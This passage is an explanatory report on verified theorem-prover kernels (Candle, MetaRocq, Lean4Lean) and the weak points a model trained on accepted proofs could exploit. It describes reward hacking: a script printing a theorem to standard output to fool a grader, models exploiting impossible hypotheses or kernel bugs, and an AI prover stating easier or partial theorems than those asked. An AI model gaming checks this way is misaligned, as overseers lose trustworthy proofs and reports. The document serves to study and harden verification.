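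The result weakens the case for keeping every kernel tiny. HOL Light's users check its kernel by reading 500 lines, so each extra feature makes it harder to trust. Candle's users rely on a proof instead, so its developers can add a complicated feature if they extend the proof to cover it.

In 2025 Abrahamsson, Myreen and three colleagues reported in *Fast Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* that they had copied the function, with only minor changes, into the kernel of HOL4, the program that checked Candle. This made evaluating part of the CakeML compiler inside HOL4 about ten times faster. But the soundness proof covers the version in Candle, and HOL4 runs its copy on an ordinary ML system. Anyone who uses the faster HOL4 to build a verified program therefore must trust slightly more unverified kernel code.

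### Library coverage and use on AI-generated proofs

The end-to-end theorem does not guarantee that Candle accepts valid proofs, so people have to test this on real libraries. According to Abrahamsson, by 2022 Candle could run most of the scripts that HOL Light loads at startup and many of those in two other collections, one based on a well-known list of 100 theorems.

The remaining scripts need changes because CakeML lacks some features of OCaml. In 2022, for example, it had no record types and no general function for comparing values of any type. The CakeML project maintains a copy of HOL Light's source files with patches for Candle. The patches affect how many proofs Candle can accept, but a mistake in a patched script cannot make the kernel export an invalid theorem.

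There is little public evidence on how Candle performs with AI-generated proofs. As of late November 2026, none of the 58 titles on the CakeML project's publication list mentioned proofs written by language models. In 2026 Kumar publicised the launch of his company, which uses Candle, with his false Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. He therefore has a commercial interest in how Candle compares with Lean, but Candle's soundness proof is public and others can run it.

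The list does include verified checkers for other machine-generated proofs. Some check the output of SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true, and others check results about graphs. In each case, a large unverified program finds an answer and evidence for it, which a small verified program then checks. This shows that the design works in practice on proofs that no person wrote. It is weaker evidence that the design resists deception, because nobody trained those solvers by rewarding them for whatever the checker accepted.

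To use Candle in training, a laboratory would need either a model that writes HOL Light scripts or a way to translate Lean proofs into Candle's simpler logic, which is difficult.

### What users still have to trust

Candle takes several things out of the trust base that remain in Lean's. According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, CakeML has its own verified memory management and large-number library. The buffer overflow in Lean's runtime and a possible mistake in GMP are faults in the corresponding parts of Lean. These parts of the trust base remain:

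- **HOL4.** Users have to trust its logic, its kernel and the system on which the developers ran it. A soundness bug in HOL4 could have let a mistake in the proof about Candle go unnoticed.
- **The machine model.** HOL4 proves facts about a mathematical description of the processor, memory layout and foreign functions. The CakeML project has tested its processor models extensively, but testing cannot show that a model is right in every case.
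- **The operating system and C code.** Candle runs on Linux and uses C code to communicate with it. Users have to trust that code, the C compiler that builds it and Linux itself.
- **The hardware.** A processor with a design fault or a corrupted bit of memory may not do what the model predicts. The CakeML project has also compiled programs for a processor with a verified design, but Candle runs on ordinary x86-64 machines.
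- **The definitions in the soundness proof.** If the formal rules of the logic were wrong, or `ok_event` required too little, HOL4 could check the proof correctly and the result would still not mean what people think it means.
- **The reading of the printed theorem.** Someone has to decide whether the statement, with all the definitions in its context, is the one they wanted.

A script can use an ordinary print command to display any text, including text that looks like a theorem. This does not contradict the end-to-end theorem, which covers only the kernel's output channel. But according to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, that channel goes to standard output by default, as ordinary printed text does. A training system that searched standard output for the expected theorem could therefore reward a script that had printed the theorem without proving it. Users can send the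 channel elsewhere by editing a C function and rebuilding the program, and a laboratory would have to choose a destination that the script cannot write to.

### Does the proof only move the trust?

One objection is that Candle's users have exchanged trust in HOL Light for trust in HOL4, a prover of the same general design that also runs on a complicated, unverified ML system. Carneiro observed in 2019 that Candle could not recheck the proof of its own correctness, because CakeML could not run HOL4 and Candle's kernel could not handle many of the techniques in the compiler's correctness proof. *Developments in Formal Proofs* also acknowledges that verifying the logic inside itself does not permanently settle the question of trust.

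Carneiro hopes to use Metamath Zero to prove its own verifier correct. Abrahamsson points out that Metamath Zero has no formal semantics, so the finished proof would show that the verifier follows its rules but not that the rules lead only to true statements. Some doubt would also remain because a faulty verifier might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness.

The best reply is that HOL4 had to check one body of work by people who wanted it to be right, while Candle may have to check millions of scripts from a model that gains from any fault. The model cannot send anything to HOL4, so a soundness bug there does not help it directly. With an ordinary checker, the model only has to find a mistake, but a bug in HOL4 matters only if the developers happened to trigger it, it hid a real mistake in Candle, and the model then finds that mistake.

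This reply is strong for the kernel and the compiler, but it does not cover the C code, the operating system or the hardware. The model's scripts run on the real machine, and the theorem gives no protection if that machine differs from its description in HOL4. The strength of the reply also depends on who wrote the correctness proof. If a laboratory had an AI system write the proof for a new checker, HOL4 would also be checking an untrusted author's work, and a soundness bug in HOL4 would matter as much as one in Lean.

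## Proving a checker correct for Lean and Rocq

Neither Lean's official kernel nor Rocq's has a correctness proof like Candle's, but two projects are working towards one. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, combines a formal description of Rocq's logic with a verified checker, all written in Rocq. Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker for Lean, is a complete program with a partial correctness proof, and both are written in Lean. Lean and Rocq use dependent type theory, so their kernels do far more work than HOL Light's, and a correctness proof has to cover all of it.

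### Why dependent types make the proof harder

In dependent type theory, types can contain values that need calculating. "A list of length 2 + 2" and "a list of length 4" are different expressions for the same type, and the kernel has to recognise this before it can apply the following rule:

> If e has type α, and α and β are equal by definition, then e also has type β.

Lean's and Rocq's kernels compare two types by reducing both (unfolding and simplifying them), a calculation that HOL Light's kernel does not do itself. Carneiro describes the amount of computation needed to compare types in Lean in the worst case as "galactically large". A practical kernel therefore depends on shortcuts, and a correctness proof has to show that every shortcut is valid.

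In Lean, typing and equality also depend on each other. The rule above uses equality to give a term a type. Another rule, proof irrelevance, makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal, so the kernel has to infer the types of two terms before it can check whether they are equal. Proving a fact about typing therefore soon requires a fact about equality, which in turn requires a fact about typing. Rocq handles proof irrelevance differently, so MetaRocq can define equality without mentioning types, which Carneiro says "massively simplifies matters".

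Reduction in Lean does not always end. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand constructed a proof term that reduces forever in a logic like Lean's. Their example does not produce a contradiction, but it rules out any proof that Lean's kernel would always finish without a time limit. Lean's rules also allow equalities that the kernel cannot find. Three corner cases in Breitner's arena seem, from their names, to illustrate this, since the official kernel accepts that a = b and b = c but rejects a = c.

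Inductive types add another difficulty because the kernel derives their recursors and computation rules from the user's declaration, as *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains. A correctness proof has to show that the derived rules are safe for every declaration a user could write, including those that define types in terms of each other or nest types inside other types.

### MetaRocq

MetaRocq begins with a specification, which defines Rocq's terms as a data type and states formally when a term has a given type. Matthieu Sozeau and his colleagues then wrote a checker and proved it sound and complete for the part of Rocq that the specification covers. Soundness means that every term the checker accepts has a type under the specification, and completeness means that the checker accepts every term that has one. Lean's checker cannot be both sound and complete because Lean's typing rules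 are undecidable.

The soundness proof assumes that reducing a well-typed term always terminates. MetaRocq's developers cannot expect to prove this within Rocq, because doing so would prove Rocq's consistency, contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They also assume the correctness of Rocq's guard checker, the part of the kernel that decides whether a recursive function always stops. Without this check, a function that calls itself forever can appear to prove anything. Carneiro notes that complex guard checkers have caused soundness bugs, so MetaRocq's proof assumes the correctness of one of the parts most likely to be wrong.

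Lean's kernel relies on recursors instead of a guard checker, so the difficulty moves to generating the recursors correctly.

MetaRocq also leaves out some features of Rocq. One is eta-conversion, which treats a function f as equal to the function that takes x and returns f(x). Another is template polymorphism, which lets a single definition, such as lists, work at several universe levels. Without these features, the verified checker cannot yet check Rocq's standard library, although work on eta-conversion is under way. A laboratory that trained a model on ordinary Rocq proofs could not use the checker for the final check of the model's proofs.

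The work has still uncovered a bug in Rocq. It concerns strengthening, the property that if two terms are equal in a context with an extra variable, and neither mentions that variable, then they are also equal without it. Carneiro cites the MetaRocq team's discovery of the bug as evidence that this property, though it sounds obvious, is far from trivial.

### How Lean4Lean works

Carneiro built a checker with all the features that ordinary Lean projects use and left most of the proof for later, whereas MetaRocq's developers have a nearly complete proof for a checker that lacks some features. In an early preprint, he reported only "some initial steps" towards verification. By the time he published the paper in 2026, the proof covered the main checking functions.

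Lean4Lean performs almost the same steps as the official C++ kernel, in the same order. Carneiro compared the two by having lean4checker run the official kernel on the same compiled files:

| Library | Official kernel | Lean4Lean | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own library | 37.0 seconds | 44.6 seconds | 21% |
| Batteries, an extended standard library | 32.5 seconds | 45.7 seconds | 41% |
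| Mathlib with both of the above | 44.5 minutes | 58.8 minutes | 32% |

Carneiro puts the overall slowdown at between 20 and 50 per cent. In the arena's November results it is 20 per cent on Mathlib.

The proof connects two descriptions of a Lean expression. The kernel's description has twelve kinds of expression, including large numbers, text strings and labels used by the elaborator, while the formal theory's has six. A formal translation relates the two, for example by expanding `let` expressions and turning a stored number into a long chain of successors. The chain for a large number would not fit in a computer's memory, but it only has to exist mathematically.

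The kernel's functions call each other in a tangle, which Carneiro broke by singling out four of them. Two simplify a term, one compares terms and one infers a term's type. Leaving out some technical conditions, their specifications are:

```
simplify e    returns e'     ⇒   e ≡ e'
compare s t   returns true   ⇒   s ≡ t
infer e       returns α      ⇒   e : α
```

The sign ≡ means equal by definition in the formal theory, and the colon means "has type". These specifications don't cover what happens when the comparison fails, so they rule out false acceptances but not false rejections.

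Carneiro also had to deal with the possibility that the checker might not terminate, because Lean normally requires a function to terminate before anyone can prove things about it. He limited the checker to 1,000 nested calls to the four functions, and it reports an error if a proof reaches the limit. The limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib, and it spares his proof from having to assume that reduction terminates, as MetaRocq's does. A hostile file can trigger the error, but this doesn't let a false proof through.

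Lean4Lean is stricter than the official kernel about arithmetic. Before it uses fast native addition, it checks that the file's definition of addition satisfies a + 0 = a and a + (n + 1) = (a + n) + 1. By induction, these equations guarantee that native addition agrees with the definition on every pair of numbers. The official kernel skips this check. Carneiro calls this technically unsound, but exploiting it would require replacing Lean's most basic library file, which Lean does not support. Lean4Lean also does not support running compiled code as part of a proof, a feature that Mathlib avoids.

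### What Carneiro has proved so far

The following table gives the status of each part in the 2026 version:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Basic facts about typing, such as that substitution preserves types | Proved |
| The four main functions meet their specifications | Proved for a fixed environment, with the gaps below |
| Unique typing, and the claim that equal function types have equal parts | Conjectured |
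| Strengthening | Conjectured |
| Inductive types and projections | The program handles them, but the proof does not cover them |
| Adding a declaration to the environment | Not yet verified |
| An experimental method for comparing universe levels | Not yet verified |

The proof covers most of the steps in checking `t1`, the small theorem from the start, but not the last one, in which the kernel adds the theorem to the environment. Carneiro considers this the most significant gap in the verified program, since a kernel that cannot add anything is unusable. The largest theoretical gap is inductive types, because he has not yet formally defined which rules an inductive declaration should generate. Natural numbers, lists and even equality are inductive types in Lean, so almost every theorem in Mathlib relies on code that the proof does not cover.

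Unique typing is the conjecture that if a term has two types, those types are definitionally equal. The checker relies on this conjecture when it reuses earlier results. If it has found that a equals b and b equals c, it concludes that a equals c. The formal rules allow this step only if both equalities hold at the same type, and unique typing would guarantee that they do.

Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis presented unique typing as a theorem, but the proof contains an error. Because typing and equality depend on each other, he sorted derivations into numbered levels. When a term from level i has a term from level j substituted into it, the proof needs the result to be at the higher of the two levels, but he can guarantee only level i + j. For levels 3 and 2, that is level 5 instead of 3, so the induction on levels fails. He still believes the conjecture and thinks methods from MetaRocq may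 help prove it.

The error does not affect the thesis's other main result, because that result can be proved without unique typing. It says that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory with some additional large sets (inaccessible cardinals) is consistent. But Carneiro proved this on paper, for the logic of Lean 3. Lean 4 added nested inductive types to the kernel, along with a rule that a record equals the record rebuilt from its fields, so the old proof no longer applies directly. A 2023 thesis by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. Carneiro doesn't expect the rule about records to cause unsoundness, and he plans to formalise the consistency proof in Lean.

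### The bug that a failed proof uncovered

Carneiro found a soundness bug in Lean because he could not prove a lemma. When the kernel infers the type of a function, it uses a shortcut for functions that ignore their argument. To recognise such a function, it must check whether an expression contains an unbound variable. Searching the expression each time would be slow, so Lean stores the result with every expression, in 20 bits of a 64-bit number.

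A value above about a million does not fit in 20 bits. Lean checked for larger values, but when it found one, it printed an error message and continued with a default value of zero. A zero meant that the expression had no unbound variables, so the kernel could treat an expression that depended on a variable as if it were constant. A variant of the fault let Lean treat two different universe levels as equal, which leads to a contradiction.

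Ordinary testing would probably have missed this bug, since it appears only in expressions nested far more deeply than people write. The proof exposed it because the lemma had to hold for every expression. The bug also affected the official kernel, which uses the same data structure for expressions.

Lean's developers removed the danger by making the program crash when the value doesn't fit, but a problem remains in Carneiro's proof. He still assumes that the stored value is always right, whereas Lean can prove from the visible definition that the value never exceeds the 20-bit limit. The two statements conflict for a large enough expression, so he calls his assumption unsound. The real program would crash on any such expression, but Lean's logic doesn't represent the crash. Strictly speaking, anything follows from a false assumption, so until he removes it, readers have to judge for themselves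 whether the proof ever uses it where it fails.

### Checking each inductive type by translation

Carneiro still has to prove that Lean's procedure for inductive types is right for every possible declaration. An alternative is to check the result for each declaration as it arrives, by rebuilding the type from simpler ones. A tree whose nodes hold lists of trees is a convenient example:

```
inductive Tree where
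  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

This type is nested, because `Tree` appears inside `List`. Lean's kernel temporarily replaces `List Tree` with a new type, which can be called `Trees`, and checks the two types together:

```
Tree      node : Trees → Tree
Trees     nil  : Trees
          cons : Tree → Trees → Trees
```

It then generates the recursors and puts `List Tree` back in place of `Trees`. Lean 3 did the equivalent work outside the kernel and went one step further, by merging such a pair into a single type with a tag:

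```
T tree    node : T list → T tree
T list    nil  : T list
          cons : T tree → T list → T list
```

The Lean 3 kernel therefore only ever saw single inductive types.

A checker can return to the older method and keep the newer kernel. For each complicated declaration, untrusted code builds a model from simpler types, defines the constructors and recursors as ordinary functions in that model, and proves that the computation rules hold. The kernel checks these definitions and proofs like any others. If they pass, the declaration adds nothing that the simpler types could not already provide, so it can lead to a proof of False only if the simpler logic was already inconsistent. Mistakes in the procedure for nested types then do not put soundness at risk. Isabelle and HOL Light already have this protection.

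The kernel treats a computation rule as an equality by definition and applies it automatically, but the model may provide only a proof that the two sides are equal. That should be enough for soundness, because the two sides stand for the same object in the usual set-theoretic interpretation. Single inductive types, arithmetic and the comparison of terms also remain in the trust base.

The arena entry ind-models appears, from its name, to use this approach. It is written in Lean and gives the right verdict on all 97 invalid and 150 valid tests. It checks Mathlib in 36.0 minutes, compared with 33.7 for the official kernel. If the extra 7 per cent comes from checking a model for every inductive type in Mathlib, those checks add little time.

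The detailed results suggest that ind-models runs the official kernel and adds a further check. On the eight speed tests that take the official kernel more than ten seconds each, the two checkers' times are within 2 per cent of each other. They also agree on all 28 corner cases that both finish, and neither finishes the remaining two. But on one test involving projections from a structure, a kind of inductive type, ind-models takes 129 times as long. If this reading is right, ind-models would protect against faults in the rules for inductive types but not against faults elsewhere in the official kernel.

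### Other checkers in the arena

The arena tests how checkers behave, and its results table does not record whether a checker has a correctness proof. Seven of the arena's 36 entries are written in Lean, where a developer can write a program and prove theorems about it in the same language. A proof about a checker written in Rust or COBOL would first need a formal semantics for that language.

Lean4Lean is the only one of the seven checkers with a partial correctness proof documented in Carneiro's paper. Con-leche may also have a correctness proof. The arena uses an export of the con-leche project as a test file, and at 669 megabytes it is larger than the 557-megabyte export of Lean's standard library. A checker's code alone should not need that much space, so the project may contain or import a large body of mathematics. But file size is weak evidence that somebody has proved the checker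 correct.

One of the two metalean entries accepts four invalid proofs and the other accepts five, so neither can have a valid soundness proof that covers everything it accepts. Judging by the tests' names, all of these invalid proofs involve nested inductive types. The vow-lean-kernel checker can't have such a soundness proof either, despite the "sound-by-construction" label in Lean Kernel Arena's listing.

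### Does the proof cover the kernel people run?

Most Lean users rely on the C++ kernel, and nobody has proved anything about its code. The theorems in Lean4Lean don't directly cover that kernel, but Carneiro argues that they are still relevant because the two programs do the same things in the same order, so most of the bugs and oddities he found in one also exist in the other. The overflow bug supports his argument, since work on the idealised theory led to the discovery of a real fault in the official software.

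However, a proof about Lean4Lean does not necessarily apply to the official kernel, because the two programs behave differently. In the arena, Lean4Lean rejects seven valid tests that the official kernel accepts, including a 1.5-gigabyte project on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. These false rejections do not affect soundness, but a proof about Lean4Lean would also not reveal a bug that exists only in the official kernel's C++ code, such as a memory error.

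A user can avoid this problem by relying on Lean4Lean's own verdict, although it is somewhat slower and produces those false rejections. The proof would then cover the source code of the checker the user relies on, but not the machine code that runs. Lean's compiler and runtime have no correctness proof, whereas Candle's theorem covers the compiled program. Rute (2025) similarly argued that verifying the tools that compare proofs with trusted statements would give people confidence only "up to their trust in the full TCB stack", meaning everything underneath the verified code.

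Using Lean4Lean in this way also gives up some independence. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, the program derives directly from the C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. A finished proof would more than make up for this by ruling out bugs in the logic, including inherited ones. The present proof cannot rule them out for inductive types, the most complicated part of Lean 4's kernel.

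Lean's own kernel checks the proof about Lean4Lean but, as with HOL4 and Candle, this matters little if the people writing the proof want it to be right. With an adversarial model, the larger risk is a mismatch between the theory and the running program. An honest user is unlikely to write an expression that the program handles differently from the theory by accident, but rewarding a model for accepted proofs also rewards it for finding one.

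## The case that the kernel is not the weakest point

Even if Carneiro finished his proof and every other Lean checker were also free of faults, a model could still present a wrong result as proved. A checker only tests whether a proof fits a formal statement. Someone else has to judge what the statement means, and some proofs also rely on compiled software that no kernel examines. If most failures happen in those places, adding another checker strengthens the part of the system that already fails least.

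The clearest example is the redefinition of addition that Rute posted, which makes Lean accept a theorem that reads 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's elaborator looks up a record to find which function the plus sign stands for between two natural numbers, and Rute's extra line supplies a record that points to multiplication. The kernel therefore receives the claim that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true. Nanoda, Lean4Lean and a kernel with a complete correctness proof should all accept it too. Rute points out that this isn't a soundness bug. Requiring every checker to agree gives no protection here, because accepting the claim is correct.

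### What theorem is it?

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagines that someone hands over computer files and claims they contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He splits the reader's problem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files contain a valid derivation, which a machine can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the derived formula means what people mean by Fermat's Last Theorem. A machine can't settle this second question because it requires comparing a formula with an informal statement.

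To understand what has been proved, a reader has to read the formal statement, any extra assumptions, and every definition the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. The reader can skip the lemmas because the checker has verified them. Pollack concludes that this is no harder than understanding the statement of a theorem in a journal. That seems right when the definitions come from a library that many people have read. It is too optimistic when the prover supplies the definitions, as in Rute's example, where Lean's ordinary display also hides the change.

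Pollack saw that the programs that parse and print formulas also have to be right, because people read text on a screen while the checker works on a formula stored as a tree. Freek Wiedijk later named a property, Pollack-consistency, after him. Kubota, writing on the Isabelle mailing list, defines a system as Pollack-consistent if it can correctly parse the formulas it has printed. In a Pollack-inconsistent system, the statement on the screen may not be the one the system proved.

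Mark Adams, who develops the theorem prover HOL Zero, describes how HOL Light can display theorems misleadingly. Its variable names can contain spaces and logical symbols, so a name can look like part of a formula. The trivial theorem that some number equals a given variable can then look like the false claim that some number equals every number. HOL Light also leaves out types when it prints, so a theorem about a type with only one member can seem to hold for every type. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Adams reports similar flaws in how Isabelle, Coq and Mizar display theorems.

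Pollack-consistency doesn't rule out every misleading display. In a reply to Kubota, Adams noted that a system could print "true" as "false" and then read "false" back as "true", which would pass the test but mislead every reader. He calls the missing property faithfulness. Rute's example also passes the test without being faithful, since Lean can read "1 + 0 = 0" back as the formula it printed while the redefinition is in force.

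Kubota thought a prover's printer and parser should ideally be immune to a malicious user, but that this was probably possible only in less interactive provers such as HOL Zero. Adams designed HOL Zero to print formulas unambiguously and offered $100 to anyone who found a flaw in its logic or display. As of 2016, the most recent flaw he had listed was from 2011.

### Auditing a finished formal proof

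Adams lists six reasons to doubt a large formal proof:

- Nobody can reproduce the result.
- The formal statement is wrong.
- Someone has added contradictory axioms.
- The prover makes unsound inferences.
- Readers misinterpret the display.
- The parts come from separate sessions that don't fit together.

A second kernel mainly helps catch unsound inferences. Adams proposes that an outside expert audit the whole project and assume malicious intent, instead of arguing that an honest mistake is unlikely. The auditor replays the original proof, exports it to a trusted system, and then examines that system's final state: its display settings, its axioms, the theorem, and all the definitions the theorem depends on.

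He tried this on the main part of Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's project to formalise the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. The replay took about 3.5 hours. Exporting the proof took seven hours and produced 159 megabytes of compressed files. HOL Zero checked them in about six hours, and a version of HOL Light did so in just over half an hour. Both systems displayed the same final theorem.

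Adams then read the theorem. In the formal version, every sphere packing has a constant c such that, for any radius r of at least 1,

```
N(r)  ≤  πr³/√18 + c·r²
```

Here N(r) is the number of unit spheres whose centres lie within distance r of the origin. Dividing by r³ turns the left side into a density, since a unit sphere has volume 4π/3 and the large ball has volume 4πr³/3. On the right, π/√18 is the density that Kepler conjectured, about 74 per cent, and the error term c/r tends to zero as r grows. So the formula matches the informal conjecture, provided that "packing" is defined correctly. Adams also checked that definition, which requires any two centres to be at least two units apart.

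He did not check the definitions of distance, ball and counting, or the parts of Flyspeck that depend on large computations. He had also worked on Flyspeck, so by his own standard the audit was not independent. It still shows how much a person has to read to review a single well-known theorem after its proof has been machine-checked.

In the same paper, Adams altered a page of Flyspeck's proof script so that it proved a false theorem, and challenged readers to find the trick. The trick relied on a function elsewhere in the project that overrides OCaml's type checker. A person could easily miss it among scripts thousands of lines long, but the exporting version of HOL Light would have failed to build the altered file. This is a reason to send proofs to a separate checker, so Adams's work supports both sides of the argument.

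### How often the statement is wrong

Recent audits allow rough estimates of how common bad statements are. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) covers all 488 problems in miniF2F. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of open problems, solved problems and supporting statements from Google DeepMind and others. People review every contribution to the collection. In *From 67% to 97%* (2026), posted on GitHub, igorrivin reports giving Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, problems from a classic analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő. Aristotle had to write both the formal statements and the proofs.

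| Source | Statements | Wrong or defective |
|---|---|---|
| *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* | 488, written for a benchmark | About 40% contained an error |
| igorrivin | 823, written by Aristotle | 32.7% did not match the problem |
| *Formal Conjectures* | 7,559, reviewed by people | 291 errors fixed, equal to 3.8% of the present total |
| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | About 10,000, including overlapping versions | 398 defects certified by machine |

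These figures measure different things. The 398 defects include counterexamples to the theorem and contradictory hypotheses. About 4,400 other findings are warnings, for instance about division by a value that might be zero (Lean defines 2/0 as 0). Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution against reading their totals as error rates, because the same problem can appear in several versions. The 291 errors in *Formal Conjectures* are only those that somebody has found and fixed.

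The Aristotle figure needs the most care, because igorrivin is promoting a competing system that scored 97.4 per cent on the same problems. Lean accepted proofs for 97.6 per cent of the 823 problems, so at least 249 had an accepted proof of something other than the required result. But in two of the three published examples, Aristotle proved supporting lemmas and never stated the main theorem, an omission that a reader or a simple comparison would catch. In the third, more worrying example, Aristotle was asked to show that certain weights can balance any whole number in exactly one way, but proved only that a way exists.

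Even with generous allowances, the known kernel faults are far fewer. There have been five in more than five years: Himmel's remainder by zero, the arithmetic fault that nanoda rejected, Carneiro's overflow and the two faults of July 2026. Hanson's disputed case would make six.

Wrong statements can block an honest prover or help a dishonest one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a ProverBench problem that swaps two variables in the solution of an equation, which makes the theorem false, so no honest prover can prove it. In an early version of CombiBench, a statement assumed that no number below N was a period of a certain sequence. Zero is below N and trivially counts as a period, so the assumption was impossible and anything followed from it. A model rewarded for accepted proofs can earn reward when assumptions are impossible but not when theorems are unprovable, so training would favour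 exploiting the mistakes that make problems easier.

A model that writes its own statements can also change a theorem until it can prove it. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* notes that many repairs in ordinary programming change what the program is supposed to do, but that such a repair defeats the purpose of a proof.

### Proofs that trust compiled code

Some Lean proofs depend on running a program. The tactic `decide` has the kernel evaluate a yes-or-no procedure by unfolding its definition, which can be very slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the procedure, runs the machine code, and adds an axiom asserting the result. The export file contains the axiom but not the computation behind it, so an independent checker that reads the file can accept or reject the axiom but can't check whether the program gave the right answer.

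This adds the compiler and the runtime to the trust base, along with every place where Lean's developers have told the compiler to replace a function's logical definition with faster code. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Niels Voss estimated that Lean contains hundreds of such replacements and thought it very unlikely that all were correct. Lean doesn't track them the way it tracks axioms.

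One of these replacements led to a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. The security company Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, traces it to a function that extracts part of a text string. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original. Combining a proof by ordinary evaluation with one by native evaluation therefore made an empty string equal to a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from that contradiction.

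Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code-review skill. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining disagreement five days after it. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault, and 4.34.0-rc1 includes the patch. The kernel was not at fault, because it had received the native result as an axiom. The axiom report showed this extra axiom, so anyone who allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks forbid `native_decide` or restrict it carefully.

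Banning the tactic does not help people who want to run the verified program itself. Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, found the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime by attacking lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent attacking the code would not give up because the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in generated inputs, for about 19 hours.

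The agent found no faults in the verified code, but it found a crash in the archive reader, which nobody had verified. The reader took a size from the file's header without checking it, and could try to allocate several exabytes of memory. The theorem about compression does not rule out this crash, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send any file.

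The overflow was more serious. When the runtime stores an array of bytes, it adds 24 bytes of overhead to the requested size. If that size is close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to a small number, and the runtime reserves about 23 bytes for data that may be far longer. Gopinathan reports that the overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Unlike some other runtime faults, it has not led to any known proof of False, but it was dangerous for anyone running verified software on hostile files, even if every theorem was true.

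Proving that a program meets its specification may not show that the program is useful. Voss gives the example of a homework assignment to write a program that takes a number and returns a larger prime. A student could prove that such a function exists without saying how to compute it, then hand in a program that has the required type but runs forever.

### Why a kernel fault can still matter more

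Existing tools close several of these gaps. Comparator's trusted challenge file blocks Rute's redefinition, and its list of permitted axioms blocks the false proof that Trail of Bits found. Its sandboxes confine hostile code. Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement is right, but people can examine that statement before anyone has a proof to defend.

*Formal Conjectures* gives examples of important claims whose formal statements were written before their proofs, so the people who wrote the statements could not have shaped them to suit the proofs. After mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere, formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed both. OpenAI used the collection's statement for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, changing only details such as imports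 and notation.

The maintainers also include small test theorems to check that definitions behave as intended, and they regularly set AI provers to prove or disprove the statements. According to *Formal Conjectures*, inspecting the results mainly exposes mistakes in the formalisation. Some mistakes still get through, such as an unintended extra hypothesis that was in the statement of Erdős Problem 124 when Aristotle proved it. The result stood only because the proof never used the hypothesis.

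Counting faults also leaves out how much an attacker gains from each one. An impossible hypothesis makes only one theorem easy to prove. If 4 per cent of the statements in a training set are exploitable and a model can honestly prove 30 per cent of the rest, exploiting that 4 per cent raises its average reward from 0.30 to about 0.33. A reusable proof of False would raise it to 1. One kernel fault could therefore do more damage to a training run than hundreds of bad statements.

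How much the kernel matters compared with other weak points depends on who writes the theorem statements. If a laboratory fixes them in advance, compares every submission with them and allows only the standard axioms, the kernel is one of the few things the model can still exploit, and a second checker is an easy precaution. If the model also translates the problems into Lean, it can get its reward by stating and proving easier theorems, which extra kernels do not prevent.

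## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that passed two checkers

In March 2026, de Moura argued that an attacker would have to defeat every Lean checker with one proof. At that time, nobody had publicly defeated even two. Four months later, the official kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, both accepted the same false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeatedly halving the number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

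Ramana Kumar, one of the researchers whose work led to Candle, published the disproof on 25 July in a repository that he had produced with AI assistance. A disproof would normally name a number that never reaches 1. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), Kumar's disproof purported to prove only that such a number exists. The disproof contained no `sorry`.

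On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had reported the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, reduced the repository to a short proof of False and filed it as issue 14576. According to De Moura's post-mortem, which skybrian excerpts, the developers pushed a fix within an hour. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

It isn't clear when Kumar knew that the result was false. According to IT之家, he first claimed a refutation and then discovered while reviewing it that the same method would make Lean accept `False`. This account is hard to reconcile with his use of the disproof to publicise his company.

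### The argument that disappeared

The bug in the official kernel was in the step that replaces part of a nested inductive type with a temporary auxiliary type, as it replaced `List Tree` with `Trees` in the earlier example. Carneiro explained on the Lean chat server in 2023 that, because of this step, Lean accepts a nested type only if it is concrete enough to unfold.

Some types take a parameter that none of their constructors' fields mention. De Moura calls these parameters phantom. In the following example, `Labelled` takes a type α and a number n, and n is only a label:

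```
inductive Labelled (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | wrap : α → Labelled α n

inductive Chain where
  | stop : Chain
  | next : Labelled Chain 5 → Chain
```

`Chain` is nested because it appears inside `Labelled`. The kernel replaces `Labelled Chain 5` with an auxiliary type, here called `Aux`, and checks the two types together:

```
Chain     stop : Chain
          next : Aux → Chain
Aux       wrap : Chain → Aux
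```

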